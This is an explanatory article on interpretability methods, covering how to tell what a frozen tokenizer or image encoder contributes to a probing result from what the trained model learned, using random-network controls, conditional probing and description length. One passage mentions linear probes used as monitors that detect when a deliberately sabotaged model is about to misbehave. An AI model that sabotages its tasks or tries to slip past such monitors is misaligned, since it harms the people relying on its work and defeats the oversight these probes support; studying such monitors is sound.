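# Separating the contribution of a frozen input encoder from that of the learned model in interpretability findings

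## Input encoders, trained models and what interpretability methods measure

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network has learned, mostly by examining its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. An input encoder first turns raw text or pixels into symbols or vectors, which a second network, the downstream model, then processes. Developers often freeze the input encoder, meaning that they do not update it while they train the downstream model. When a researcher finds a pattern inside the downstream model, such as a direction in its activations that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, the model may have learned that pattern, or the pattern may already have been present in the encoder's output. Telling these apart takes extra experiments, and several published claims had to be scaled back after researchers ran them.

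### From a sentence to vectors

GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model from OpenAI that researchers still study because it is small and public. Its tokenizer, a fixed rule for cutting text into units from a finite vocabulary, splits the sentence "This is a sentence" into four tokens: "This", " is", " a" and " sentence", with each space attached to the word after it. Their IDs are 1212, 318, 257 and 6827. Each ID is a row number in the token embedding table, which holds one vector per vocabulary entry. *VASAE* (2026), a paper on labelling internal features, gives GPT-2 small's vocabulary as 50,257 tokens and its vector length as 768 numbers, so the table contains about 38.6 million adjustable values. Looking up the four rows gives a 4 × 768 grid of numbers. GPT-2 then adds a learned vector for each position to produce layer 0, the input vectors before any attention or other processing.

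The vocabulary comes from data. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) works through the usual algorithm, byte-pair encoding, on the string "aaabdaaabac". The most frequent pair is "aa", so the algorithm replaces it with a new symbol, Z, giving "ZabdZabac". It then replaces "ab" with Y ("ZYdZYac") and "ZY" with X ("XdXac"), which reduces the string from eleven symbols to five. On real text, the algorithm starts from the 256 possible bytes and merges pairs until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

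Handwritten rules also limit which tokens merging can create, and *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2026) gives several examples. Most tokenizers never merge across a space, so "New York" cannot become one token however common it is. GPT-4's rules cut long numbers into groups of three digits, which turns "1337" into "133" and "7". The vocabulary also depends on the corpus, so a tokenizer built from web text is more likely to have a token for the typo "teh" than one built from edited prose.

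The choice of tokenizer can determine what a model has left to learn. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* (2022) shows the tokens for "2 + 2 = 4" under several tokenizers. With the GPT-3 tokenizer, the first "2" has ID 17 and the second, which includes its leading space, has ID 362. These IDs refer to separate rows of the embedding table, so any similarity between their vectors has to come from training. The GPT-4o tokenizer splits off the space, and both digits get ID 17. If a researcher found that GPT-4o treats the two digits as the same, that finding would reflect the tokenizer rather than something the model learned.

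### From an image to vectors

*VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), which describes a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity, lists the shape of the image data at every stage. The input is a 384 × 384 pixel image with three colour values per pixel. An image network called SigLIP divides it into a 27 × 27 grid of 729 squares, each 14 pixels wide. A patch embedding, which applies the same linear map to every square, turns the 588 numbers in each square into a vector of 1,152. Each of these vectors depends on only one square. SigLIP's attention layers then mix information across the whole image and output another 729 × 1,152 grid. A small trainable projector expands each vector to 4,096 numbers, then reduces it to 2,048, the width of the language model's word vectors. The resulting 729 vectors join the text tokens in the sequence.

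SigLIP stays frozen by default in this system, but its developers had already trained it to match images with text. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy* (2026) gives a figure of 40 billion image-text examples for training SigLIP's successor, SigLIP 2. An encoder trained this way could easily have learned the distinctions people write about in captions. If a language model's activations then separate cats from dogs, the separation may come from the encoder's training on captions, and the language model may have contributed nothing.

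The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 share a single frozen SigLIP encoder. Finding the same visual distinction in all three is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since all three receive it from that encoder. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes vision and audio encoders that stay frozen during pre-training, but the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no vision encoder and takes patches of pixels directly. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) says that freezing encoders is common but that the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. Anyone interpreting such a model has to check which parts its developers updated and at which stage.

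### Codebooks

Some systems turn images, sounds or robot actions into ID numbers, much as a tokenizer does with text. They use vector quantization (VQ), which replaces each piece of the input with the nearest entry in a codebook, a finite list of vectors. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of this method in an agent that plays a survival game. In the first, a trained network converts each frame into an 8 × 8 grid of vectors and matches each vector to one of 512 learned codebook entries, so a frame becomes 64 integers. The codebook keeps changing during training, so the meaning of an ID is unstable.

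The second version involves hardly any learning. It cuts the 63 × 63 frame into 81 squares of 7 × 7 pixels and compares each square with the entries in a codebook. If the squared distance to the closest entry is below a threshold, the square gets that entry's number. Otherwise the square is added as a new entry, and entries never change. The codebook still depends on data, because its entries are squares from frames the agent has encountered.

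| Component | Set by hand | Learned before the downstream model | Learned together with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Splitting rules, vocabulary size | The vocabulary, by counting in a corpus | Nothing |
| Token embedding table | Vector length | Usually nothing | Every row |
| Patch embedding | Patch size, vector length | All weights, if it belongs to a frozen encoder | All weights, if the model trains on pixels directly |
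| VQ codebook | Number of entries or distance threshold | The entries, if developers then freeze it | The entries, if they keep updating it |
| Frozen pretrained encoder | Architecture, image resolution | All weights | Nothing, though a projector behind it may learn |

### Notation

Here x is the raw input, E is the input encoder, and e = E(x) is what the downstream model receives. The downstream model up to the layer a study examines is f, the activation there is h = f(e), and y is the property of interest, such as "this noun is plural" or "this picture shows a cat". For GPT-2, e is the list of four ID numbers, and the embedding table is the first step of f because it trains with the rest. For VectraYX, e is the 729 × 1,152 grid. The boundary between E and f depends on the question. Someone studying SigLIP itself would treat the patch embedding as the encoder and the later layers as the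 downstream model. Wherever the boundary falls, f cannot recover information about x that e has lost, though it can make the remaining information easier to read.

In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all these models, the input also persists in a very direct way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the activation at layer ℓ, leaving aside a rescaling step, as

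h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything the attention and feed-forward blocks of layers 1 to ℓ have added),

where h_0 is the layer-0 vector. The input vector stays in the sum at every depth unless a later block happens to cancel it. A property that a researcher reads off at layer 20 may have been sitting there since layer 0.

Measuring layer 0 as well is the obvious check, but its scores can mislead when a name spans several tokens. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open language models, splits 97% of the study's place names and names of historical figures into several tokens, typically three. At the last token of such a name, layer 0 holds only the vector for a fragment, so a poor score there partly reflects that no layer has yet combined the name's tokens.

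### What the three main tools report

A linear probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts y from h. In the simplest case it computes W·h + b, and the researcher fits W and b on labelled examples and tests them on new ones. High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the activation's entries is enough to recover y. It doesn't show whether later layers use that information or how it got into h. Low accuracy doesn't show that the information is missing, since h may contain y in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

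A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, without labels, to approximate h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. For GPT-2 small, the list might have 6,144 directions, eight times the 768 entries of h, with perhaps 32 active on any one token. A standard version minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the reconstruction, z is the list of coefficients and λ is the weight on the sparsity penalty. Researchers then collect the inputs that most strongly activate each direction and use them to name it. A direction together with those inputs is an SAE feature. Neither term measures the model's behaviour, and one could train the same kind of SAE on e. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) does something close to this, using SAEs inside Gemma 3's vision encoder, which stayed frozen while the language model trained. Their features therefore belong to the encoder,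 though they could easily be called "Gemma 3 features".

Attribution scores each part of the input for its influence on a particular output. One common method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a token or pixel changed slightly. The resulting ranking or heat map shows which parts of the input influence the output, but not what the layers in between do with them. The input encoder also determines which parts can receive a score. If "dogs" is one token, no token-level score can separate the influence of the animal from that of the plural. Barez and colleagues point out that some attribution methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, in which case the map cannot show what the model learned.

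Papers cite such results to say that a model "represents" y, usually meaning that a probe for y did well, or did better than some reference. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes the convention of comparing against static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context, and proposes measuring only what the activation adds to them. Philosophers have proposed stricter conditions. Harding (2023) gives three: h carries information about y, the system uses that information for its task, and h can misrepresent y. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts all three, while *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third. Probing on its own addresses only the first, a weakness that *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025)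 also notes.

None of the three conditions concerns where a property was computed, so a property that a frozen encoder computed and the downstream model then uses could satisfy all of them. Evidence that the model represents y is therefore not enough to show that the model learned y.

### Where a finding can come from

If a probe on a language model's activations distinguishes plural nouns from singular ones with high accuracy, the result could have at least five causes.

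- The input encoder may have supplied it. Altıntaş and colleagues use the example of a tokenizer that cuts "dogs" into "dog" and "s". A probe at the last token of each noun then needs only to detect "s".
- Corpus statistics may suffice. Plural nouns keep company with "these", "many" and "are", so vectors computed from word co-occurrence would tend to group them without any network processing the sentence.
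- The untrained architecture may pass it along. A transformer with random weights still gives different tokens different vectors, and a probe can learn which vectors go with which label.
- The interpretability tool may have manufactured it. A flexible enough probe can memorize its examples, and if the same nouns turn up in the test set, memory looks like a discovery.
- Training may have produced it. Predicting "are" after "the dogs" rewards a model for tracking number, including in words where the spelling gives no hint.

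Researchers usually intend the last of these, but each of the others can account for part of the same score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analyses found "emotional" regions in a dead fish. The paper describes a similar test on BERT, a 2018 language model, with all its weights randomized. A simple probe on the activations for 300 film-review sentences still predicted whether the review was positive at better than a trivial rate. The tokenizer presumably accounts for some of this result, since it still gave "awful" and "wonderful" different IDs. The paper classifies the mistake as a mismatch between measurement and claim, in which the researcher measures whether a property is decodable and reports that the network computes it.

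The difference matters most when people use such findings to judge what a model knows or is. Barenholtz re-examined claims that language models contain maps of the world and represent pain and emotion, and could decode much of the same information from static word vectors. People already discuss findings of this kind when considering whether AI systems might be sentient. If the vocabulary of the test sentences accounts for most of a "pain" score, the score is poor evidence about the model, whether or not the model has an inner life. Language models do beat the word vectors on several tests, and Barenholtz does not conclude that they lack world models.

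Engineering decisions also depend on which component a finding comes from. Retraining a language model will not restore a detail that its frozen vision encoder discards, and a regularity that comes from one tokenizer may vanish in the next model. The component can be irrelevant, however, when a probe is used only as an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that almost perfectly detected when a deliberately sabotaged model was about to misbehave. Such a monitor needs only that the information is present and that the probe keeps working on new inputs.

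## What a downstream network can and cannot add to its input

Information theory sets a hard limit on what a downstream model can contribute to a finding. The mutual information between a property y and an activation h is

I(y;h) = H(y) − H(y|h),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about y, in bits, before anyone looks at h, and H(y|h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Because h = f(e), anyone who has e can work out h, so h cannot reduce the uncertainty by more than e already does:

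I(y;h) ≤ I(y;e).

The output of a downstream network f cannot contain more information about the original input than the encoder's output e does. This is the data-processing inequality, and it holds whether or not f is trained. If two photographs produce the same e, no later layer can distinguish them.

A downstream model can still discard information, as a cat-or-dog classifier does with fur colour. It can also combine information from different positions. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give the example of "love", which is the subject of "love is blind" and the object of "greed can blind love". Because the word is the same in both, only a layer that uses the neighbouring words can encode the difference in the vector at "love". This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which applies to the whole input sequence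 rather than to each position separately. Finally, the model can rearrange information so that a simple probe can read it.

Mutual information does not measure this last kind of work. Pimentel and colleagues make the mild assumption that BERT never gives exactly the same vector to two different words-in-context. One could then in principle reconstruct the sentence from the vectors, so BERT's activations carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The same is true of a network with random weights if it also keeps different inputs distinct, so mutual information cannot show that a model has learned anything.

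### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense it carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. For any realistic reader it carries almost none. Their remedy is to define information relative to a family V of permitted predictors, which in this setting are the probes:

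H_V(y|h) = the lowest average of −log₂ g(y|h) that any probe g in V can reach,

I_V(h→y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y|h),

where H_V(y) is the same minimum for probes that receive no input. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed noise level, it comes to R², the share of variance explained, multiplied by the variance of y. For restricted families the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

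The result depends as much on V, the family of probes, as on the representation h. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a vector can encode y in a highly nonlinear form, so that its mutual information with y is high but its usable information about y is low. Saying "the model represents y" is therefore a claim about both the model and a kind of probe.

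Pimentel and colleagues drew a different lesson from the inequality. They argued that if probing is meant to estimate mutual information, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. They trained deep probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, once from BERT's vectors and once from fastText, a set of static word vectors. The estimate was higher for BERT in only five languages. In Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower, even though in theory BERT's vectors contain at least as much information, since one could recover the word from BERT's vector and then look up its fastText vector. The probes had too little data to learn to do this. So even a powerful probe was partly measuring how easy the information was to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues asked for a formal definition of that ease. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021)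 proposes a measure that accounts for limited data, and this measure does not obey the data-processing inequality either.

### Exclusive-or: an untrained layer that helps

Suppose two tokens, a and b, are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. Let y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the tokens differ and 0 if they match. The input e = (a, b) determines y, so I(y;e) is 1 bit, although either token alone gives 0 bits about y.

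A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b + c and answers 1 when the result is positive. To get every case right it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- c ≤ 0, for the input (0, 0)
- w₂ + c > 0, for (0, 1)
- w₁ + c > 0, for (1, 0)
- w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, for (1, 1)

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, while adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so the probe gets at most three cases right. The probe a + b − 0.5 achieves this, failing only on (1, 1). But the linear probe with the lowest average loss assigns each answer a probability of one half in every case, so the usable information is zero bits.

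Now put one layer of ReLU units in between. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum plus a constant and replaces negative results with zero. Two units with hand-picked weights are enough:

| a | b | y | r₁ = ReLU(a + b) | r₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1) | r₁ − 2r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is a weighted sum of r₁ and r₂, so a linear probe can compute it, and it equals y.

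Random weights also work, given enough units. The four inputs are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. A random ReLU unit's output is zero on one side of a random line and rises linearly on the other, which in effect folds the square along that line. Once the four corners no longer lie in a common plane, a linear probe can reproduce any labelling of them. Extra units don't prevent this, because the probe can give them zero weight.

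*Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun, 2022) proves in general that a wide enough random ReLU layer makes any two bounded sets of points with some minimum distance between them linearly separable, with probability as close to 1 as desired. For N points and a failure probability η, the width the theorem requires grows only with the logarithm of N/η, but it rises steeply as the gap between the sets shrinks relative to their spread. The theorem guarantees that a separating boundary exists, but not that a probe can find it from a few hundred labelled examples.

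*Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (Liu and Yang, 2026) extends earlier separation guarantees to many unbounded sets, using two random layers, but also gives examples where random networks fail. In one, the first class is a horizontal strip that extends infinitely to the right, and the second is a pair of similar strips above and below it. A hand-built network can separate the classes by measuring a point's height and ignoring its horizontal position. Random weights have zero probability of ignoring horizontal position exactly, and the paper shows that random networks of any fixed depth and width fail on this example. Training can therefore achieve separations that random weights cannot. Text and image inputs are bounded, however, and for them the practical obstacle is network width.

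### Three scores instead of two

A gain over the encoder-only baseline is not by itself evidence of learning. In the exclusive-or example, a linear probe scores 75% on the encoder's output and 100% on the random layer, and training contributed none of that 25-point gain. The random layer isn't specific to exclusive-or, since it makes every other labelling of the four cases linearly readable too.

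Current studies still often stop at that baseline. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) describes probes that sort texts into ten emotions. A probe on a language model's input embeddings reached 54.5%, about the same as a classifier using only weighted word counts (54.6%), and a probe on layer 11 reached 63.6%. The word-level scores show that most of the performance needs no deep processing. But none of the study's four baselines is an untrained network, so the remaining nine points could come from training, from random mixing of the words in each text, or from both.

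Separating these takes three measurements with the same examples and the same type of probe:

| What the probe reads | What can produce a high score |
|---|---|
| e, the encoder's output | The encoder, regularities in the test data, the probe itself |
| f₀(e), from a downstream model with random weights | All of these, plus mixing across positions and random nonlinear features |
| f(e), from the trained downstream model | All of these, plus training |

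The random network must have the same architecture as the trained one, and one random draw is not enough because results vary between draws. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating the random networks as a null hypothesis and measuring how often one of them matches the trained model's score. With 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The paper also warns that some effects are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomized network, and correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't catch those.

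Researchers must also decide what to randomize, since training usually shapes a language model's token embedding table too. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) kept the trained word vectors of ELMo, a 2018 language model, and randomized only the layers above them. Even with random weights, those layers beat the word vectors alone in probing. This control isolates the effect of training on the upper layers, whereas randomizing the table as well would test the effect of training the whole model.

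### Why the differences are not shares

Subtracting the three scores from one another is legitimate, but for several reasons the results do not divide the total into separate contributions of 55 points from the encoder, 5 from the architecture and 10 from training.

The differences depend on the probe and on the dimension of its input. In the exclusive-or example, a probe with its own hidden layer scores 100% on the raw tokens, so the 25 points attributed to the architecture disappear. If h has 4,096 entries and e has 768, the probe on h has more than five times as many weights to fit, which may explain some of the improvement. Expanding e to the same width with a random layer is a reasonable check.

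Differences between scores look small when both are near the maximum. In the English part of the study by Pimentel and colleagues, a word's part of speech has 3.61 bits of uncertainty. The fastText vectors leave 0.39 bits unexplained, and BERT leaves 0.23. BERT's advantage is 4.4% of the total uncertainty but about 40% of what fastText left unexplained, and neither percentage is the model's true share.

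The input vectors and the upper layers also interact, because trained layers depend on the vectors they were trained with. Suppose training the upper layers adds 20 points with trained word vectors but 5 with random ones. The upper layers' measured contribution is then 20 points if the researcher replaces them first and 5 if the researcher replaces the word vectors first.

*How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) shows, using data from particle detectors, that the contribution of training varies with the network, the task and the probe. Probes on networks with random weights already did far better than a naive classifier. Training helped ResNet more than PointNet, whose random version was already especially good on one of the two tasks. Switching from a linear to a nonlinear probe helped little on that task and more on the other, especially after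 training.

### Conditional probing

Plain subtraction has another weakness, which Hewitt and colleagues set out to fix. It can make the model appear to have lost information even when h contains exactly what e lacks. For example, if the word alone determines the part of speech for 90% of tokens, and h carries a clear signal only for the other 10%, a probe on h does much worse than a probe on e, so score(h) − score(e) is negative.

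Conditional probing gives the probe both vectors. It computes

score([e; h]) − score([e; 0]),

where the square brackets join two vectors end to end and 0 is a vector of zeros that fills the empty place. In the imagined case this comes to about 10 points. With log loss as the score, the difference estimates conditional usable information, I_V(h→y|e), which cannot be negative except through estimation error, since a probe can always ignore h.

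Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo, which has two layers above its word vectors. On part of speech, plain subtraction put the first layer 0.20 bits above the word vectors and the second 0.16 bits above. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline between the layers was in information the word vectors already held. In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, plain subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that the part missing from the word vectors persists much deeper. For named entities and sentiment, both methods showed the same trend.

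The method does not replace the untrained-network control, because in the exclusive-or example it gives the random layer a score of one full bit. When e is the complete input, h is a function of e, so the Shannon conditional information I(y;h|e) is always zero, and a positive conditional score can only mean that h makes y easier to decode. When e is the vector of a single word, as in the ELMo tests, the score also includes what the neighbouring words reveal about y. Pimentel and colleagues point out that with perfect probes this second part would measure how much context helps once the word is known, which is a property of the language and not of the network. The informative comparison is between the trained model's conditional score and that of its random twin.

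### Description length in place of accuracy

A probe's accuracy does not measure how hard it was to predict the labels from the activations. Voita and Titov measure this difficulty as the fewest bits a sender would need to transmit the labels to a receiver when both already have the activations. If the activations have a clear structure with respect to the labels, the message can be short.

In the online version, Alice sends the labels for the first 0.1% of the examples uncompressed. She and Bob then train the same probe on those examples, and she uses its predictions to compress the next batch of labels. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the data each time, until Bob has all the labels. The total message is short if the probe learns from few examples. A second version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights,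 and needs fewer bits for weights whose exact value doesn't matter.

Voita and Titov compared accuracy with description length on a control task from earlier work, which gives each word a random part-of-speech tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can only memorize such tags. On ELMo's word vectors, a probe reached 96.3% accuracy on the random tags and 93.7% on the genuine ones. The description length, measured with an online code, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the genuine ones. Across ten probe designs on these vectors, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

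This makes it a better measure for the three-way comparison, and one can combine it with conditional probing. It does not replace a control, though. A random layer can also shorten the code, so a short code for the trained model means little without the code length for an untrained one.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

If the trained model clearly beats a copy with random weights, conditional on the input and with a shorter code, then training made y easier to read. This may be only a by-product of training, and the model may not rely on y for anything.

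In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one network's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% when the same network was trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In networks of the same design trained on the full data, starting from random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%, where chance is 50%.

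A model's answers can also fail to reflect information that a probe can read from its activations. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether six open-weight language models could tell if German texts were written by a person or an AI. Linear probes on the activations separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. A classifier that used only short word sequences also did well, so the probe result reveals little about the models. On a different task, judging whether negated statements are true, probes scored at or near ceiling in every model, yet several base models answered poorly until post-training improved their answers. The probe scores were already so high that they could hardly have reflected this improvement.

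Researchers find out what a model uses by intervening on its activations. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied this method to an image model that counts simple shapes. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the vectors at the shapes' positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching those vectors didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the count was hard to read from the vectors at those positions, but patching them did change the answer.

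Patching also worked in the early layers, where copying in the vector of an extra shape changed the model's answer from one to two. These layers come so soon after the patch embedding that much of the vector is still the embedded image patch, which is black where there is a shape and blank where there is none. The model clearly uses this information, which was already in the input.

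## Probing networks with one part left untrained

The untrained-network control became common in language research in the late 2010s. The usual downstream model at the time was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running state. Its input often came from a frozen table of static word vectors, so researchers could keep good word vectors, leave the LSTM random and measure how much a probe could still find. Transformers have since replaced LSTMs, but the early experiments remain the clearest demonstrations of how well a probe can score on a random network.

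### Random networks above good word vectors

In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) fed frozen fastText vectors into an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions. To get one vector per sentence, they took each unit's highest value across the words. They trained copies of this network on translation, parsing and several other tasks, and left one copy untrained, with random weights. They then probed every copy for ten properties, using 100,000 training sentences for each property. As a baseline without the LSTM, they averaged the fastText vectors of the words in each sentence. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, for five of the properties.

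| Property | Chance | Averaged word vectors | Random LSTM | LSTM trained on English–French translation | LSTM trained on inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 86.7 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 80.7 |
| Top-level phrase structure | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 70.5 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 65.1 |
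| One word replaced by another | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 62.1 |

For tense, neither the random LSTM nor training adds much to the averaged vectors. Verbs in the same sentence tend to share a tense, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense was also the most common one. Since fastText vectors already encode tense, averaging them is nearly enough to identify the main verb's tense. Averaging doesn't help detect swapped words, because the average is the same in any order. The random LSTM still reached 70.6% on that task, probably because multiplying by a random matrix at every step preserves some information about each word's position. Training on translation added only three points.

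Networks trained on inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, scored lower than untrained networks on all ten properties. Yet they gave the best results on practical tasks such as sentiment classification. A trained network that scores below its untrained counterpart may therefore still have learned something useful, while discarding information that its task did not require.

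Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, focused on the practical tasks. They placed several kinds of random network on top of frozen GloVe vectors, another set of static word vectors, and trained only a simple classifier for each of ten tasks. On average, the best random network for each task came within 1.7 points of InferSent, an LSTM trained on many labelled inference examples. These networks beat SkipThought, which took about a month to train, by an average of 0.4 points, although SkipThought was disadvantaged by its older word vectors.

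Part of the apparent benefit of a trained network comes just from the width of its output vectors. One of the random designs ignores word order. It multiplies each 300-number word vector by a random matrix to get 4,096 numbers, then pools the results over the sentence. On a task that sorts questions by type, pooling the original vectors gave 81.5% accuracy, pooling the widened ones gave 88.8%, and InferSent, whose sentence vectors also have 4,096 numbers, reached 90.8%. Most of InferSent's advantage over the original word vectors on this task therefore required neither training nor an LSTM. Wieting and Kiela recommend a random projection of equal width as the standard baseline.

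They also randomized the word vectors, which lowered scores by another 5.4 points on average. The drop was 9.3 points on one sentiment task but only 0.9 on recognizing paraphrases. Random vectors contain no information about which words are similar, such as "awful" and "dreadful", so a sentiment classifier learns nothing about words missing from its training examples. The classifier can still detect when two sentences contain the same word, which helps a lot in recognizing paraphrases.

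Some of InferSent's published accuracy came from the way the test data was prepared. Programs usually process sentences in batches and pad the shorter ones with zeros to make their lengths match. If a network then takes each unit's highest value over the padding as well as the words, a maximum that would have been negative becomes zero. The standard test software sorted sentences by length before batching them, and in a set of product reviews, 59% of the sentences acquired zeros this way. Of those, 82% were labelled positive, so a classifier could use the zeros as a clue to the label. When Wieting and Kiela retrained InferSent and excluded the padding, its accuracy on these reviews was 83.4%, compared with the published 86.3%. A random network can benefit from the same zeros, so comparing it with InferSent would not necessarily reveal the problem.

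The two studies disagree about whether a random LSTM can tell when a word has been replaced with an unsuitable one. Conneau and colleagues' random LSTM scored 73.3%, which surprised them because the word vectors barely help and the position of the replacement was random. They suggested that some other bias in the architecture was responsible. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored 49.7% on the same test, which is chance. The experiments differ in their word vectors and network width, among other things, and neither paper explains the gap. The 73.3% is therefore weak evidence that random LSTMs in general can detect such replacements.

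### Random layers in ELMo

The layers above ELMo's word vectors are also LSTMs. To randomize only these layers, Voita and Titov used random orthonormal matrices, which rotate vectors without stretching them. They probed for seven properties, four of which appear below. The figures in parentheses are description lengths in kilobits, measured with the online code.

| Property | Trained word vectors | Random first layer | Trained first layer |
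|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% (462) | 95.7% (294) | 97.8% (192) |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.9% (175) | 90.3% (106) | 94.0% (74) |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% (1,149) | 77.6% (1,081) | 86.4% (570) |
| Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 89.9% (60) | 90.7% (65) | 92.9% (51) |

The random layer helps most with parts of speech and grammatical relations. It mixes in neighbouring words, and a neighbour such as "the" is a strong sign that a noun will follow. The random layer helps less with types of phrase, where the trained layer is almost nine points better. For deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the random layer has a longer code than the word vectors, even though its accuracy is slightly higher.

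The random layer's measured contribution also depends on which code is used. For types of phrase, the random layer saves 68 kilobits under the online code but 304 under the variational code. The trained layer saves almost the same amount under both, 579 and 578 kilobits respectively. A researcher who reported only one code could therefore describe the same random layer as either nearly useless or about half as good as a trained one.

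Voita and Titov also compared ELMo's layers to identify the effect of training. The two random layers had almost identical code lengths on every task, while the trained second layer had longer code lengths than the trained first layer on most tasks. Stacking random layers did not produce this difference, so it must come from training.

### What probes read in a random BERT

Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (*Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, 2023) made this comparison in transformers. They probed mBERT (multilingual BERT) and a similar model, XLM-RoBERTa, for grammatical properties such as the case of a Finnish noun or the tense of an English verb. Their 247 probing tasks cover 42 languages. One control kept the trained embedding table and randomized the layers above it, and another randomized both.

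| Average accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Everything random | Trained embeddings, random layers | Fully pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 41.0% | 67.0% | 73.5% | 90.4% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 41.0% | 70.1% | 74.7% | 91.8% |

A completely random mBERT scores 26 points above the simplest guess. Acs and colleagues conclude that probes on random models read little except word identity, as Zhang and Bowman found for recurrent networks in 2018. Their main evidence is that hiding the two words on either side of the target, or shuffling the whole sentence, changed the random models' scores by less than a point. The same changes affected the scores of the pretrained models, which use context. They also report that probes on the random models did about as well as probes on those models' embedding layers.

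"Word identity" needs qualification here. No target word appeared in both the training and test sets, so the probe cannot have relied on memorizing whole words. mBERT's tokenizer splits these targets into about three pieces on average, and in 98% of the tasks the probe used the vector at the last piece. Presumably it learned which endings go with which label, and the tokenizer had already split off many of those endings as separate tokens. Much of the 67% may therefore come from the tokenizer.

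A probe on mBERT's trained embedding layer alone reached about 80%, and adding random layers above it lowered the score, whereas ELMo's random layers raised the score. The difference may be due to the architecture or to the amount of probe training data, since the ELMo probes had up to two million labelled examples and the mBERT probes had 2,000 per task.

Acs and colleagues decided against using random models as baselines because a probe succeeds on them in a different way than it does on a pretrained model. That is a good reason not to treat the difference in scores as a measure of how much grammar the model learned, but it is less of a reason to drop the control. Probing a random model gives a direct estimate of how well a probe can do using token identity, and without that estimate the 90.4% score would seem to come from pretraining alone.

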